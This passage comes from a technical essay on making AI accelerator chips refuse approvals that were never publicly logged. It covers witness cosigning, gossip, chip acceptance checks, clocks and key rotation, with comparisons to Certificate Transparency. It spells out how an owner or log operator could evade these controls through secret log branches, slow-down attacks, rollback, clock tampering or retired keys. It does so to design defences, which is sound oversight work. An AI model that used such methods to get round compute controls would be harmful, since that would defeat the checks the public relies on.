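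Size can also reveal confidential information. AUDIT's proofs reveal the length of a hidden message unless the sender pads it to a standard length, and the proofs that Karthikeyan and colleagues produce reveal their number of steps. Padding every secret file to, say, 64 kilobytes would add almost no overhead for the fleet. The public minimum rule can also leak information. Berrang and colleagues warn that a public specification might, in the extreme case, be precise enough for a reader to reconstruct the secret system. If the approvers proved that a secret compute limit was below 10²⁷, then below 2 × 10²⁶, and so on, they would soon reveal the limit.

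The approvers should not hide the number of secret approvals by logging a dummy commitment every week, because the count is one of the few things that outsiders can still use. If four of the fleet's 50 approvals are secret one year and 15 the next, people can demand an explanation without reading the secret ones.

### Limits on secret approvals

Since the public can count secret approvals but cannot judge them, it needs limits on how much damage one could do. For the example fleet, the limits might be:

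- **Number:** at most four secret approvals a year that relax any rule, and no secret renewals.
- **Age:** each expires after 30 days, and the approvers open the commitment by then.
- **Scope:** each covers at most 2,000 accelerators, and none can change the approvers' keys, the threshold, the trusted witnesses, the public minimum rule or these limits.

Secret approvals would then cover at most 5.8 million accelerator-hours a year, about 0.7% of the fleet's total. Without limits, three approvers could put the entire fleet under secret rules all year and still log every approval.

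Secret repairs need a separate allowance because they have to reach all 100,000 accelerators. If chips ran the old and new checkers together, a fleet-wide secret repair could not relax the rules, so its main danger would be stopping chips from working. The toxin definitions need an exception to the age limit because they should stay secret for longer than 30 days. They could stay sealed as long as they only added restrictions and a new group of inspectors read them every year. To approve a fifth secret relaxation in one year, approvers would first have to raise the limit in a public record.

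## Stopping a log from showing different histories to different people

An approval log exposes covert approvals only if chips and monitors read the same log, and inclusion and consistency proofs cannot ensure that they do.

### A secret branch for one data centre

The toy log has eight approvals and root 37, and a parent's hash is the last two digits of 3 × left child + 7 × right child. Suppose everyone has seen the checkpoint with root 37, and three approvers then sign a covert approval for the 2,000 accelerators at one site. The operator adds it as entry 8 in a copy of the log that only the site will see, and adds a routine renewal as entry 8 in the public copy.

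```
                    entry 8           leaf   root of the nine-entry tree
shown to the site   covert approval    44    3 × 37 + 7 × 44 = 419, so 19
shown to monitors   routine renewal    12    3 × 37 + 7 × 12 = 195, so 95
```

The operator signs both checkpoints. A chip at the site combines 37 with 44, gets 19 and accepts the approval. A monitor confirms that the tree with root 95 extends the one with root 37, reads the renewal and finds nothing wrong.

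The two branches can never rejoin, because every later root depends on entry 8. If the chips store the last checkpoint they accepted, the operator has to keep the secret branch going for as long as the site uses those chips, copying each new public approval into it. Otherwise, the operator can drop the branch once the covert approval expires after 90 days and go back to sending the site public checkpoints.

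Anyone who obtains both checkpoints can prove the fraud, because an honest operator never signs two different roots for the same size. If the sizes differ, someone with the public entries can recompute the root the log should have had at the smaller size. It is hard for any one party to obtain both checkpoints, because the site wanted the covert approval and has no reason to show its checkpoint to anyone.

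If a log gives promises instead of proofs, a dishonest operator can use an easier method, the omission attack, in which it promises to add an approval but never does. The operator then doesn't have to maintain a second branch or sign a second checkpoint that someone might find. The example fleet's chips prevent this attack by requiring an inclusion proof. To get the chips to accept an approval hidden from the public, the operator has to build and sign a tree that contains it.

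### Gossip between users

The oldest defence against split views is *gossip*, in which a log's users compare the checkpoints they have seen. Fasllija's *Split-View Attack Protection for Transparency Systems* describes two ways to do this. Users can set up a separate channel for comparing checkpoints, or attach them to messages they are sending anyway. Apple does the latter in iMessage, which puts log hashes in the encrypted part of a small share of messages. The recipient's device then compares them with its own. A user can also ask the log for its checkpoint twice, once openly and once through an anonymity service such as Tor. The service hides who is asking, so the operator cannot tailor the second answer to that user.

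Gossip has been less useful on the web. Engineers drafted a gossip system for certificate logs, but Treitz and Künnemann report that nobody implemented it. Browsers have no standard way to exchange messages with one another, and home routers and firewalls hinder connections between them.

Gossip also works only after a device has accepted something. By then an attacker may have installed software that stops the device from reporting what it saw, and Valsorda concludes that gossip does not protect against system compromise. For AI chips, the data centre's owner controls every cable in the building and could block the comparison.

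*Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, October 2026) proposes a form of gossip for users, such as those of a messaging app, who can normally reach one another only through the server they are trying to check. The server could alter the checkpoints that users send each other, so users sign them. But people lose their phones and need new keys, and the server could hand out a false key in place of the new one. If one friend were enough to vouch for a new key, an attacker who compromised that friend could vouch for a false key, use it to vouch for another, and so on through the network.

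In Fortress, Alice's contacts accept her new key only once a majority of her other contacts have confirmed it. A contact may know few of Alice's other contacts, so Fortress also introduces each user to their contacts' contacts. If the server is honest, the only inconvenience is that someone who has lost their phone must check with one contact outside the app, for example by meeting to scan a code. Kucherenko and colleagues prove that in every round, either all users get the same data from the server or at least one honest user obtains public proof of fraud.

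The proof assumes that every user is online in every round and that the attacker does not compromise users who are close together in the network. Chips would violate both assumptions, because some may be offline for months and the 2,000 chips at one site all have the same owner. The design might suit the chips' owners, who could use it to check that they had all received the same approvals.

### Auditing a sample of promises

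As another defence, Google audits a random sample of promises from Chrome users. If each false certificate has a probability *p* of being in the sample and an attacker uses *n* of them, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, that chance is 63% for an attack on 1,000 people and 1% for an attack on ten. Sampling therefore works well against mass surveillance but poorly against an attack on a few chosen targets.

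Inspectors could use the same method on the example fleet. They would pick accelerators at random and copy the approval and checkpoint that each one last accepted. If 2,000 of the 100,000 accelerators relied on a covert approval, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if owners cannot keep accelerators out of the sample or falsify what the inspectors read.

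### Whom each defence can blame

In September 2026, Treitz and Künnemann tested whether each of the web's defences identifies everyone responsible when a browser accepts a false certificate, without blaming anyone innocent. They used Tamarin, a program that either finds an attack on a protocol or proves that none exists within a mathematical model. They assumed that hashes and signatures are unbreakable, and did not model witness cosigning.

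| Defence | Who must be honest to blame the authority | Who must be honest to blame the log |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Certificate Transparency | The monitor and the logs | No way to blame the log |
| Auditing of promises | The monitor | The monitor |
| Gossip about checkpoints | The monitor and the logs | The monitor |

With plain Certificate Transparency, a dishonest log can hide a false certificate from an honest monitor, who then cannot blame anyone. Auditing solves this because the browser sends the monitor the certificate, which carries the authority's signature. This works only for certificates that someone audits.

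Gossip passes on only checkpoints. A monitor can use them to prove that the log has split, but they do not include the authority's signature on the false certificate. There may not even be a false certificate. A dishonest log could prove to a user that it contains a genuine certificate and then show the monitor a tree without that certificate, which would look just like an attack.

All three defences rely on a monitor, which could see a false certificate and fail to report it. Treitz and Künnemann sketch a remedy in which the monitor gives users signed receipts for what it has seen. If a site's owner later found a false certificate in use, the receipt would help prove that the monitor had ignored it.

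Inspectors of AI chips should therefore copy the whole approval, including the three approvers' signatures, as well as the checkpoint. The checkpoint alone is evidence against only the log's operator.

### How a witness decides whether to sign

Witness cosigning compares histories before a device accepts anything. The device can check the cosignatures offline, so an attacker gains nothing by cutting it off from the network.

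A witness needs to store only the size and root of the latest checkpoint it has signed for each log. A request from the log contains the size of that earlier checkpoint, the new checkpoint and a consistency proof between the two. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the witness then does the following:

1. Look up the log's name, and refuse if it is unknown.
2. Check the log's signature on the new checkpoint.
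3. Check that the new tree is at least as large as the old one.
4. Compare the old size in the request with its own record. If they differ, refuse and reply with the size on record.
5. Verify the consistency proof. If the old and new sizes are equal, check that the roots are identical.
6. Save the new checkpoint, then return a cosignature with the current time.

Suppose a witness has signed the public branch of the toy log, so its record is size 9 and root 95. The operator then submits the secret branch as an extension of the eight-entry tree. The witness refuses at step 4 because its record is already at size 9. If the operator resubmits the branch with an old size of 9, the witness refuses at step 5 because the branch's root is 19, not 95. The witness can also keep the request as evidence that the log has signed two roots for the same size.

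The witness must finish steps 4 to 6 for one request before starting them for another. Suppose its record is at size 8 and two requests arrive together, one for a tree of 9 entries and one for a tree of 10. A badly written program might check both against size 8, save and sign the larger tree, and then save and sign the smaller one. The record would then be back at size 9, and the operator could get the witness to sign a tree with a different tenth entry. An honest witness with bad software can therefore be as dangerous as a dishonest one. Restoring a witness from an old backup could also return its record to an earlier size.

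In Sigsum's early design, witnesses fetched checkpoints from the logs about once a minute, and getting a cosigned checkpoint could take five to ten minutes. In the current protocol, the log contacts the witnesses. *Witnessing for high-traffic log*, a discussion on Sigsum's mailing list, explains that a log can get a cosignature with a single request if it keeps track of each witness's latest checkpoint. Either method is fast enough for a log that gains about one approval a week.

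### Why five of seven

A cosignature shows only that one witness has seen no conflicting history. Verifiers guard against split views by requiring cosignatures from enough witnesses that any two cosigning groups must overlap.

The example fleet has seven witnesses and requires five. To get two branches accepted, the operator needs five cosignatures on each, or ten in total. Only seven witnesses exist, so at least three must sign both. In general, two groups of *k* witnesses chosen from *n* share at least 2*k* − *n*. An honest witness never signs both branches, so a split view needs at least three dishonest witnesses as well as a dishonest operator. Here witnesses 1 to 3 are dishonest, and the operator shows each of the honest ones a single branch:

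```
witness           1   2   3   4   5   6   7
secret branch     x   x   x   x   x
public branch     x   x   x           x   x
```

A higher threshold makes a split harder but makes the log easier to stop:

| Cosignatures required, out of 7 | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split | Witnesses that may be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 |

Requiring five of seven witnesses to sign fits a standard rule that tolerating *f* dishonest members takes 3*f* + 1 members and 2*f* + 1 signatures. Here *f* is two. Three witnesses who refuse to sign could stop all new approvals, and within 90 days every current approval would expire.

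Monitors, too, have to require five cosignatures. If they accept any checkpoint with the log's signature, the operator can have seven honest witnesses cosign the secret branch and show the monitors a different branch with no cosignatures.

### Monitors held in the past

An operator can also deceive monitors without splitting the log, by showing them an old checkpoint. Sigsum (2021) calls this a slow-down attack. For example, the witnesses sign seven checkpoints, but the monitor receives only the first three. A chip can then accept an approval that first appears under the seventh. The operator has only added entries to the log and the witnesses have followed the rules, so nobody can prove misconduct afterwards.

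Monitors can defend against this by checking the times on the cosignatures. Suppose that they demand five cosignatures less than an hour old and that no more than two witnesses are dishonest. Any five witnesses include at least three who signed the chip's checkpoint, and at least one of those three is honest. That witness will never sign a shorter tree afterwards. An hour after the chip's checkpoint is cosigned, the operator can therefore no longer produce five fresh cosignatures on an earlier checkpoint, and a monitor that doesn't receive them knows that something is wrong. When the log has no new entries, it would have to ask the witnesses to sign the same checkpoint again every hour, which the protocol allows.

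The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* does not yet specify how monitors should get fresh cosignatures. According to its last section, the mechanism is still under discussion, and monitors may need more cosignatures than devices do.

### Thousands of witnesses and one signature

A file can easily hold seven cosignatures, but not thousands. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) developed a protocol called CoSi that merges many cosignatures into a single signature, because they wanted groups of witnesses too large for an attacker to corrupt. They suggested, for example, that the operators of more than 1,000 top-level internet domains could jointly witness the domain system's root.

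The witnesses form a tree with the log at the top, so each one communicates with only a few others. Each witness has a private key *x* and a public key *G*ˣ, where *G* is a fixed public number. A round has four steps:

1. The log announces that it wants a signature.
2. Each witness picks a secret random number *v* and sends *G*ᵛ up the tree. Witnesses along the way multiply these values together.
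3. The log hashes the combined value with the checkpoint to get a number *c*, and sends *c* down the tree.
4. Each witness sends back *v* − *cx*, and witnesses along the way add up these responses.

The signature consists of *c* and the total response, *r*. Here is a toy round with two witnesses, in which *G* is 2 and *c* is 6, an arbitrary number used in place of the hash. The public keys and the step 2 values are remainders after division by 23, and the step 4 values are remainders after division by 11.

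| | Private key | Public key | Random number | Step 2 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness 1 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Witness 2 | 4 | 16 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Combined | | 8 × 16, so 13 | | 9 × 6, so 8 | 9 + 7, so 5 |

A device multiplies the public keys to get 13, then computes *G*ʳ × 13ᶜ, which is 2⁵ × 13⁶. The remainder is 8, the same as the combined value from step 2. In the real scheme, the device would hash that value with the checkpoint and check that the result is *c*. The numbers *c* and *r* stay the same size however many witnesses take part. If some witnesses are missing, the signature also lists them, and the device leaves their keys out of the multiplication.

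Syta and colleagues tested CoSi on 32 computers running up to 33,825 simulated witnesses, and added a 200-millisecond delay to each round trip. With 8,192 witnesses, a signing round took slightly over two seconds on average and never more than three. Larger groups took longer, partly because each computer was simulating so many witnesses. Collecting separate signatures was faster for small groups but became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, and an older way of sharing a signature among many parties became impractical beyond about 32.

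They also added CoSi to the software for a web certificate log, which took 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's time. Ford (2015) proposed the change as an extension for certificate logs generally in *Collectively Witnessing Log Servers in CT*. The example fleet doesn't need CoSi because five separate signatures are simpler and each can be checked alone.

### The public witness network

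A witness does not need to understand a log's entries, so one witness can serve many unrelated logs. The Google team behind transparency.dev first built the OmniWitness network, which covered Go's checksum database, Sigsum, Sigstore and others. It then designed the ArmoredWitness, a small open-source device that volunteers can plug in and leave running. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted custodians hold 15 of them. It also acknowledges that the network relies on the reputation of only one organisation, Google's team, so the 15 devices are not 15 independent witnesses.

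Several organisations now run witnesses that follow the common protocol, but many of these are for testing:

- Google runs development and staging witnesses and is still preparing its production one.
- IPng Networks runs a testing witness, which it promises to support until December 2029, and a staging witness.
- Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes one that shares a machine with the company's production certificate logs. Its monitoring does not page anyone if it fails.

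Sigsum's three production witnesses share a parent company, so the fleet's designers would probably have to recruit new organisations to get seven independent witnesses.

They would also have to plan for quantum computers, which could eventually forge today's common signatures. transparency.dev reports that witnesses can now use ML-DSA, a signature type designed to resist quantum attacks, and the witness protocol recommends it. The recommended kind of ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes instead of 64. With the log's signature and five cosignatures, a proof of logging would grow from under a kilobyte to about 15 kilobytes, which is still small enough for a chip to check offline.

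### Witnesses that no single government or supplier controls

Witnesses protect a log only if they are unlikely to become dishonest together. If each of the seven had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of three or more being compromised would be about 0.4%. If one company ran three of them, a single compromise of that company could compromise all three, raising the chance to at least 5%.

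The fleet's designers therefore cannot let just anyone become a witness, because an attacker could enrol under a hundred names. They should also make sure that no government, owner or supplier can control more than two of the seven. Here is an invented selection that looks well spread:

| Witness | Country | Software | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brazil | Program A | Own machine |
| 2 | Brazil | Program B | Cloud company X |
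| 3 | India | Program A | Own machine |
| 4 | India | Program A | Cloud company X |
| 5 | Norway | Program B | Own machine |
| 6 | Norway | Program C | Cloud company Y |
| 7 | Kenya | Program A | Cloud company X |

No country has more than two witnesses, but a malicious update to program A could take over four witnesses, and cloud company X might be able to take over three. Limiting each program to two witnesses would require at least four independently written programs. The public network still falls short of that, since IPng Networks uses the OmniWitness software and the ArmoredWitness builds on the same software.

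Some technical measures reduce the dependence on suppliers. The ArmoredWitness has reproducible firmware and a public log of its updates, so its supplier would have trouble sending a malicious version to a few custodians. According to transparency.dev, a speaker at a 2025 meeting discussed running witnesses in the cloud using confidential computing, which protects a program from the cloud company that hosts it. That would reduce the cloud company's power, but it would add the maker of the protective hardware to the suppliers that witnesses share.

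With a limit of two witnesses per country, two governments could still collude, since together they could control four. With a limit of one, it would take three governments. Syta and colleagues suggest grouping witnesses by region and setting a threshold for each region. Suppose the fleet had nine witnesses, three in each of three rival regions. If chips accepted any six cosignatures, a split would need three dishonest witnesses, who could all come from one region. If chips instead required two cosignatures from each region, the total would still be six, but a split would need a dishonest witness in every region, so a government that controlled its whole region would still need help from both rivals.

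If chips accepted two cosignatures from each of any two regions, a single dishonest witness could be enough for a split. It would sign both branches, one with witnesses from its own region and a second region, and the other with witnesses from its own region and the third. Requiring all three regions avoids this, but then two witnesses in any region could stop new approvals by refusing to sign.

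## Making devices refuse approvals that were never logged

The flexHEG update check counts only approvers' signatures, so three colluding approvers could bypass the log and its witnesses. To stop them, each chip has to run a longer check.

### The acceptance procedure

Suppose record 212 reaches a chip in the example fleet. It comes with three approvers' signatures, an inclusion proof, and a checkpoint signed by the log and five witnesses. The chip already stores the public keys of the five approvers, the log and the seven witnesses, along with the number of the last record it accepted. It then does the following:

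1. **Approvers.** Check that at least three different approvers have signed the record, and that the record covers this chip.
2. **Inclusion.** Hash the record together with its signatures, and combine the result with the hashes in the inclusion proof to get a root.
3. **Checkpoint.** Check that the checkpoint names the right log, carries that log's signature and contains the same root.
4. **Witnesses.** Check that at least five different witnesses have cosigned the checkpoint.
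5. **Freshness.** Check that today falls within the record's dates, and that those dates are no more than 90 days apart.
6. **Rollback.** Check that the record's number is higher than the stored one.
7. **Switch.** Save the new number, then start using the record.

If a check fails, the chip keeps its current record until that expires, and then locks or falls back to a restrictive baseline. Each check blocks a different attack:

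| Check | What someone could do without it |
|---|---|
| Approvers | Log a record of their own and send it to chips |
| Inclusion | Send a signed but unlogged record alongside a genuine checkpoint |
| Checkpoint | Hide the record in an obscure log that the same witnesses happen to serve |
| Witnesses | Show the chip a secret branch of the log |
| Freshness | Keep using an approval after it expires |
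| Rollback | Go back to an older approval whose checker has a known flaw |

The rollback check works because every record lists the full configuration, so a chip needs only the newest record that covers it. Petrie and Aarne describe the same protection for firmware, in which a device runs only versions numbered above a value stored in its secure memory.

The chip must not save anything until the record has passed every check. If it saved each number on arrival, a vandal could send an unsigned record numbered 999,999, and the chip would then refuse every genuine record. At step 7, the chip has to save the number before it switches. Otherwise an owner could cut the power after the switch but before the save, and still be able to go back.

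The chip must also use the keys it already stores, not keys that arrive with the record. Record 212 has a line for the log and witnesses, and if the chip took its keys from that line, three approvers could name their own log and seven witnesses of their own and pass every check.

### How much a chip has to receive and store

The signatures take up most of the space once they have to resist quantum computers. Here are the sizes in bytes for the example fleet, with Ed25519, a common current type of signature, and with the quantum-resistant ML-DSA-44:

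| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Record, at most | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Three approvers' signatures | 192 | 7,260 |
| Inclusion proof (nine hashes) | 288 | 288 |
| Checkpoint text, roughly | 150 | 150 |
| Log's signature | 64 | 2,420 |
| Five cosignatures | 320 | 12,100 |
| **Total, roughly** | **3,000** | **24,200** |

Either total is trivial for a chip that receives a new record at most once a week. The stored keys grow too. At the sizes Benjamin and colleagues give, thirteen Ed25519 public keys take 416 bytes, and thirteen ML-DSA-44 keys take about 17 kilobytes, which is a lot to fix permanently in silicon. The manufacturer could instead fix one 32-byte hash of the key list and have the keys arrive with each record. The chip would then hash the list it received and compare the result with the stored hash.

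The same growth is a serious problem on the web, where a site sends a certificate's signature and two signed promises each time a browser opens a connection. With ML-DSA-44, these would take 7,260 bytes.

### Browsers check only a promise

Web browsers enforce by far the most widely deployed rule against unlogged certificates. Chrome's market share made logging effectively compulsory for websites (Hardenize, 2021). Apple followed in October 2018 with a requirement that also covered apps and software libraries on its devices.

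A browser checks much less than the procedure above requires. It relies on signed promises from logs to include the certificate, usually at least two, instead of an inclusion proof. Two dishonest logs could therefore help a certificate authority get a browser to accept an unlogged certificate.

Browsers and devices also stop enforcing the rule when their list of logs may be out of date. New certificate logs replace old ones over time, so a browser that kept enforcing the rule with an old list would start to reject good certificates. Tong (2026), in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*, notes that Chrome and Firefox stop enforcing logging once their list is 70 days old. Bailey Basile replied that Apple devices do so after 60 days of being unable to confirm that they have the latest version.

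This makes sense for browsers, whose users would otherwise lose access to much of the web. It would be a serious flaw in AI chips, because a data centre's owner could turn off the logging requirement just by blocking updates for ten weeks. A chip with an old list should keep enforcing it, even if that means refusing every new approval.

### Apps with frozen log lists

Some apps enforce logging with third-party software that uses Chrome's list of logs. According to Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome’s CT Log Lists*, updates to the list have caused severe breakage several times, so Google has frozen the copies that these apps download. As the logs on the two frozen lists retire, the apps will run out of promises they can accept. This will affect certificates that expire from 1 January 2027 for the older list and from 1 July 2027 for the newer one.

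Google's main advice is to remove the software. For apps that nobody can update in time, it offers two fake logs, called mimics, which record nothing. Google has published the mimics' private keys, so developers can sign the promises themselves. It warns that any certificate can now pass these apps' checks without being in a real log. To alert developers it could not reach, Google scheduled deliberate failures of up to four hours each between July and November 2026. During each failure, the apps would accept only the mimics' promises.

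AI chips could face the same problem, because some will outlast the log they were built to trust. Without a safe way to change the list of trusted logs, the designers may eventually have to choose between chips that stop working and chips that accept anything. Inclusion proofs and cosignatures would at least make a leaked log key less damaging, because someone with the approval log's key would still need cosignatures from five witnesses, whereas a mimic's key alone is enough to satisfy the apps.

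### Merkle Tree Certificates

The web's next certificate design, Merkle Tree Certificates, makes logging part of issuing a certificate. The authority adds an entry to a log it runs itself, then signs the log's state. That one signature certifies everything in the log, as the mailing-list post *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* explains. The website then presents the entry, an inclusion proof, and signatures from the authority and other cosigners.

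Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says an authority cannot issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree. This guarantee depends on the cosigners. Benjamin and colleagues point out that the authority's own signature is not enough, because a dishonest authority could show different trees to different people or refuse to publish some entries.

An ordinary witness prevents only the first of these, because it checks hashes and does not receive the entries. A *mirror* prevents both, because it keeps a complete copy of the log and cosigns only what it has copied. Monitors can therefore read any certificate that carries a mirror's signature, provided that the mirror is honest and stays online. Mirrors could give AI chips the same assurance about approvals. Ten years of records for the example fleet would take about a megabyte, plus the files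 behind the hashes, so all seven witnesses could easily be mirrors.

Chrome plans to introduce the certificates in three phases:

- **Phase 1, under way since before February 2026:** an experiment with Cloudflare, in which a conventional certificate backs up every new one.
- **Phase 2, first quarter of 2027:** experienced operators of certificate logs start issuing the new certificates to the public.
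- **Phase 3, third quarter of 2027:** other certificate authorities can join, and websites can tell browsers to accept only quantum-resistant certificates for them.

That last option matters because an attacker can avoid a strong check if the browser also accepts a weaker one. AI chips would face the same problem during a changeover. A chip that runs the new procedure but still accepts old signatures-only updates gains no protection from the log.

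The companies have also begun to set cosigning rules. Chrome will require at least two cosignatures on a certificate that carries signatures, one from the authority and one from a mirror (Clements, 2026, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*). Test certificates can last at most 7 or 47 days, depending on the issuer. Apple's stricter rules, announced in September 2026, require three cosignatures, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*. Apple's announcement also caps certificate lifetimes at 7 days, as quoted by Ristić (2026) in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*.

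Cloudflare's planned certificate authority is due to issue the new certificates for public use in the first quarter of 2027, and the company has promised reproducible builds (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). Its applications to Chrome, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla were all pending in late September.

To save space, browsers will also accept certificates with no signatures. Google's servers check each log and regularly send browsers a set of trusted hashes, so a certificate needs only an inclusion proof leading to one of them. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that such a proof would take 736 bytes, less than a third of the size of one ML-DSA-44 signature. This method would suit AI chips poorly, because whoever sent the trusted hashes could include one from a secret tree, and a chip with no network connection would not receive them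 regularly.

The fleet could copy the other half of the design and have approvers sign only the log's checkpoints, never individual records. Then no signed record could circulate outside a log. But a signature on a checkpoint covers every entry so far, so an insider who slipped in a bad record might get it approved by people who had not noticed it. The public would also find it harder to tell which approvers had meant to support which record. Separate signatures take up more bytes, but with one record a week they are the better choice.

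### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute enforces logging through encryption. Each server provides a signed measurement of its software and a public key. According to Apple, the phone encrypts its request only to the keys of servers whose measurements match a release in the public log. A server running unlogged software therefore can't decrypt the request.

If the phone detects an inconsistency in the log, it sends nothing and shows an alert. According to Apple's support page, the cause may be an outage, a connection problem or, very rarely, a sophisticated attack. Apple advises users to contact Apple Support if no outage is reported. Refusing to send is the right default, but people may ignore an alert that usually has an innocent cause, and those who do report it must go to the company that runs the servers.

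Apple has an easier problem than a chip designer. The phone usually belongs to the person whose data is at risk, who has no reason to sabotage the check. An AI chip may belong to someone who wants the covert approval, so its check has to withstand tampering by an owner with physical access and plenty of time. Apple also writes the phone software that does the checking, so users have to trust that a secret update has not removed the check.

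Outsiders cannot rebuild Apple's programs, so a match with the log does not show that a server behaves as the published code suggests. That code checks the signature on a token that shows a device may use the service, but Dittmar and colleagues found that the live service apparently skips this check.

The service checked only two of the token's five fields and ignored the others, including the signature. The researchers found this by replacing one field at a time. Replacing the whole token with zeros had not revealed the flaw, because the service correctly refused that request. They also found that tokens meant for one use worked between two and five times. These flaws affect who can use the service. The study did not find that phones accept servers with unlogged software.

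Testers of AI chips should likewise use records with exactly one fault each, such as:

- three approver signatures, two of them from the same approver
- a valid checkpoint from a different log
- four cosignatures
- an expiry date of yesterday
- record 211, sent after the chip has accepted record 212

They should run these tests on chips already installed in data centres as well as on the published program, because the flaw in Apple's service appeared only on live servers.

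### Chips with no network connection

An *air-gapped* chip, one with no connection to outside networks, can run every step of the procedure on a file of 3 to 24 kilobytes that someone carries in.

New approvals should arrive well before the old ones expire, in case a delivery fails. For website certificates, Benjamin and colleagues recommend renewal about three-quarters of the way through their life. For a 90-day approval, that would leave about 22 days to fix a failed delivery. A seven-day limit like Apple's would be much harder for an air-gapped site to meet. Ristić calculates that a site renewing after four days has three days to fix a problem, or about one if it happens at a weekend.

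The main weakness is that an isolated chip cannot detect records it has not received. If record 212 revokes record 209, for example, the owner can withhold 212 from the chip and keep using 209 until it expires.

Chips could shorten this period by requiring the whole log. Every 30 days, the owner would have to deliver every new record up to a checkpoint that witnesses had cosigned within the past week. That is about four records, or 8 kilobytes plus the checkpoint. The chip would add the records to its existing tree and compare the new root with the one in the checkpoint. If the owner left out record 212, the roots would not match. A revoked approval could then last at most 37 days, if the chip has a reliable clock.

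### Chips without a trusted clock

An owner who can set a chip's clock back can keep any approval from expiring. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among the requirements for a flexHEG, and the obvious way to provide it is a battery-powered clock inside the tamper-proof enclosure. Because batteries run out, the chip also needs a safe way to recover from a dead one.

The chip can estimate the date from the cosignatures, because each includes the time when the witness signed. If at most two of the seven witnesses are dishonest, the chip can use the median of the five timestamps it receives. For example, if three honest witnesses signed on 3 May and two dishonest ones give a date in 2040, the median is still 3 May. Without this precaution, one false date could make every approval look expired and shut the chip down.

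The middle time shows only that the date is 3 May or later, since the owner might have kept the file for a year. To rule that out, the chip can generate a random number and have the witnesses sign it along with the time, which they cannot have done before the number existed. If a courier takes two days to bring back the answer, the chip can determine the time to within two days. It must stay powered while it waits so that it can measure the delay. Witnesses would need to offer this as an extra service, since an ordinary cosignature covers only a checkpoint.

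A chip with no clock could count its running hours instead. A 90-day approval would then end after 2,160 hours of use. An owner who ran the chip half the time could stretch the approval over 180 days, but would get no extra computing from it. The chip should deduct each hour before using it, because otherwise an owner could cut the power after 59 minutes and none of that time would be counted.

### The first start-up

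A new chip has not yet accepted any record, so the rollback check has nothing to compare against. The chip may also have spent a year in a warehouse, and if its clock has stopped, an owner could start it with an old approval and a checker that everyone else stopped using months ago.

The manufacturer can limit this by storing a recent record number and date in each chip before it leaves the factory. Benjamin and colleagues similarly recommend that when a browser first trusts a log, it should refuse every entry before the earliest available unexpired certificate. A chip made when record 205 was current would refuse everything up to 205, but it might still accept record 206 long after it had expired. The chip should therefore stay locked until it has obtained the time from the witnesses using a random number.

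The factory also installs the first list of keys, so a corrupt employee could give 2,000 chips a list containing a private log's key. Those chips would follow the procedure correctly and still accept covert approvals. Inspectors could detect this if each chip reported the hash of its list in a signed statement, which they would compare with the hash in the public record. They would have to check a sample of chips after delivery, when the factory no longer controls which chips they see.

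A factory reset raises the same danger, because an owner could use it to erase the number and time of the last record the chip accepted. The reset must leave both unchanged.

### Who may change the built-in keys

The chips will have to replace their log and witness keys when an organisation closes, loses a key or moves to quantum-resistant signatures. Whoever controls those changes can redirect the chips to a log that nobody else reads.

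Approvers should not be able to change the chips' list of logs and witnesses on their own. Suppose three of them sign a record that names a new log and seven new witnesses. The chips check the record with their old list, so it has to appear in the old log, and the public will see the change. But every later approval goes to the new log, which the three approvers may control completely. The old witnesses' cosignatures don't prevent this, because a witness cosigns a checkpoint without judging its entries.

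A better rule would require at least five of the current witnesses to sign a separate statement agreeing to the new list. Three witnesses could then block their own replacement, but they could already stop every new approval by refusing to cosign, so the rule would give them little extra power. Chips could also wait before using a new list, which would give outsiders time to object.

Removing a key is more urgent than adding one. In October 2026, Apple began blocking certificates from six web certificate issuers run by eMudhra, after someone compromised their private keys. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* explains that devices received the block automatically, without a software update. Some command-line tools on Macs read their list of trusted authorities from a fixed file, so they could keep accepting the certificates until a later update.

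A channel that can quickly and quietly change what devices trust would also be useful to an attacker. The fleet could therefore have a fast channel that only removes keys, and only if enough remain for an approval. Removing two approvers and two witnesses would leave three approvers and five witnesses, the minimum for an approval. The removals would still have to appear in the log. Any further removals, and all additions, would follow the slower rule.

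A log that has failed cannot record its own replacement, so Merkle Tree Certificates let an authority open a numbered successor. Benjamin and colleagues recommend that browsers refuse log numbers above a set limit, so that monitors know how many logs to watch. The example fleet's list could include one spare log from the start, with the same witnesses.

A chip that has been switched off for years may have missed several changes to the list. If it has version 3 and the current one is version 6, it should accept versions 4, 5 and 6 in turn, each with the consent of the witnesses listed in the previous version. This fails if someone has collected enough retired keys to forge a different version 4. Old keys can stay valuable for a long time. Zorz reports that Cloudflare has agreed to buy root keys from GlobalSign, another authority, because phones that no longer get updates already trust them.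 Cloudflare's purchase is public and legitimate, but someone who bought retired approver, log and witness keys could use them to deceive any chip that still trusted them. The fleet's approvers, log operator and witnesses should therefore destroy their old keys in front of observers, and a chip that has been off for more than, say, two years should need an inspector's visit before it starts again.

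## Choosing and supervising log operators

Chips that refuse unlogged approvals depend on whoever runs the log. In the example fleet, an operator that stopped working could eventually halt 100,000 accelerators unintentionally. This worry is realistic, since eight certificate logs had failed by July 2021, according to agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), and DigiCert alone lost four more in 2025.

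### A flipped bit and an exposed key

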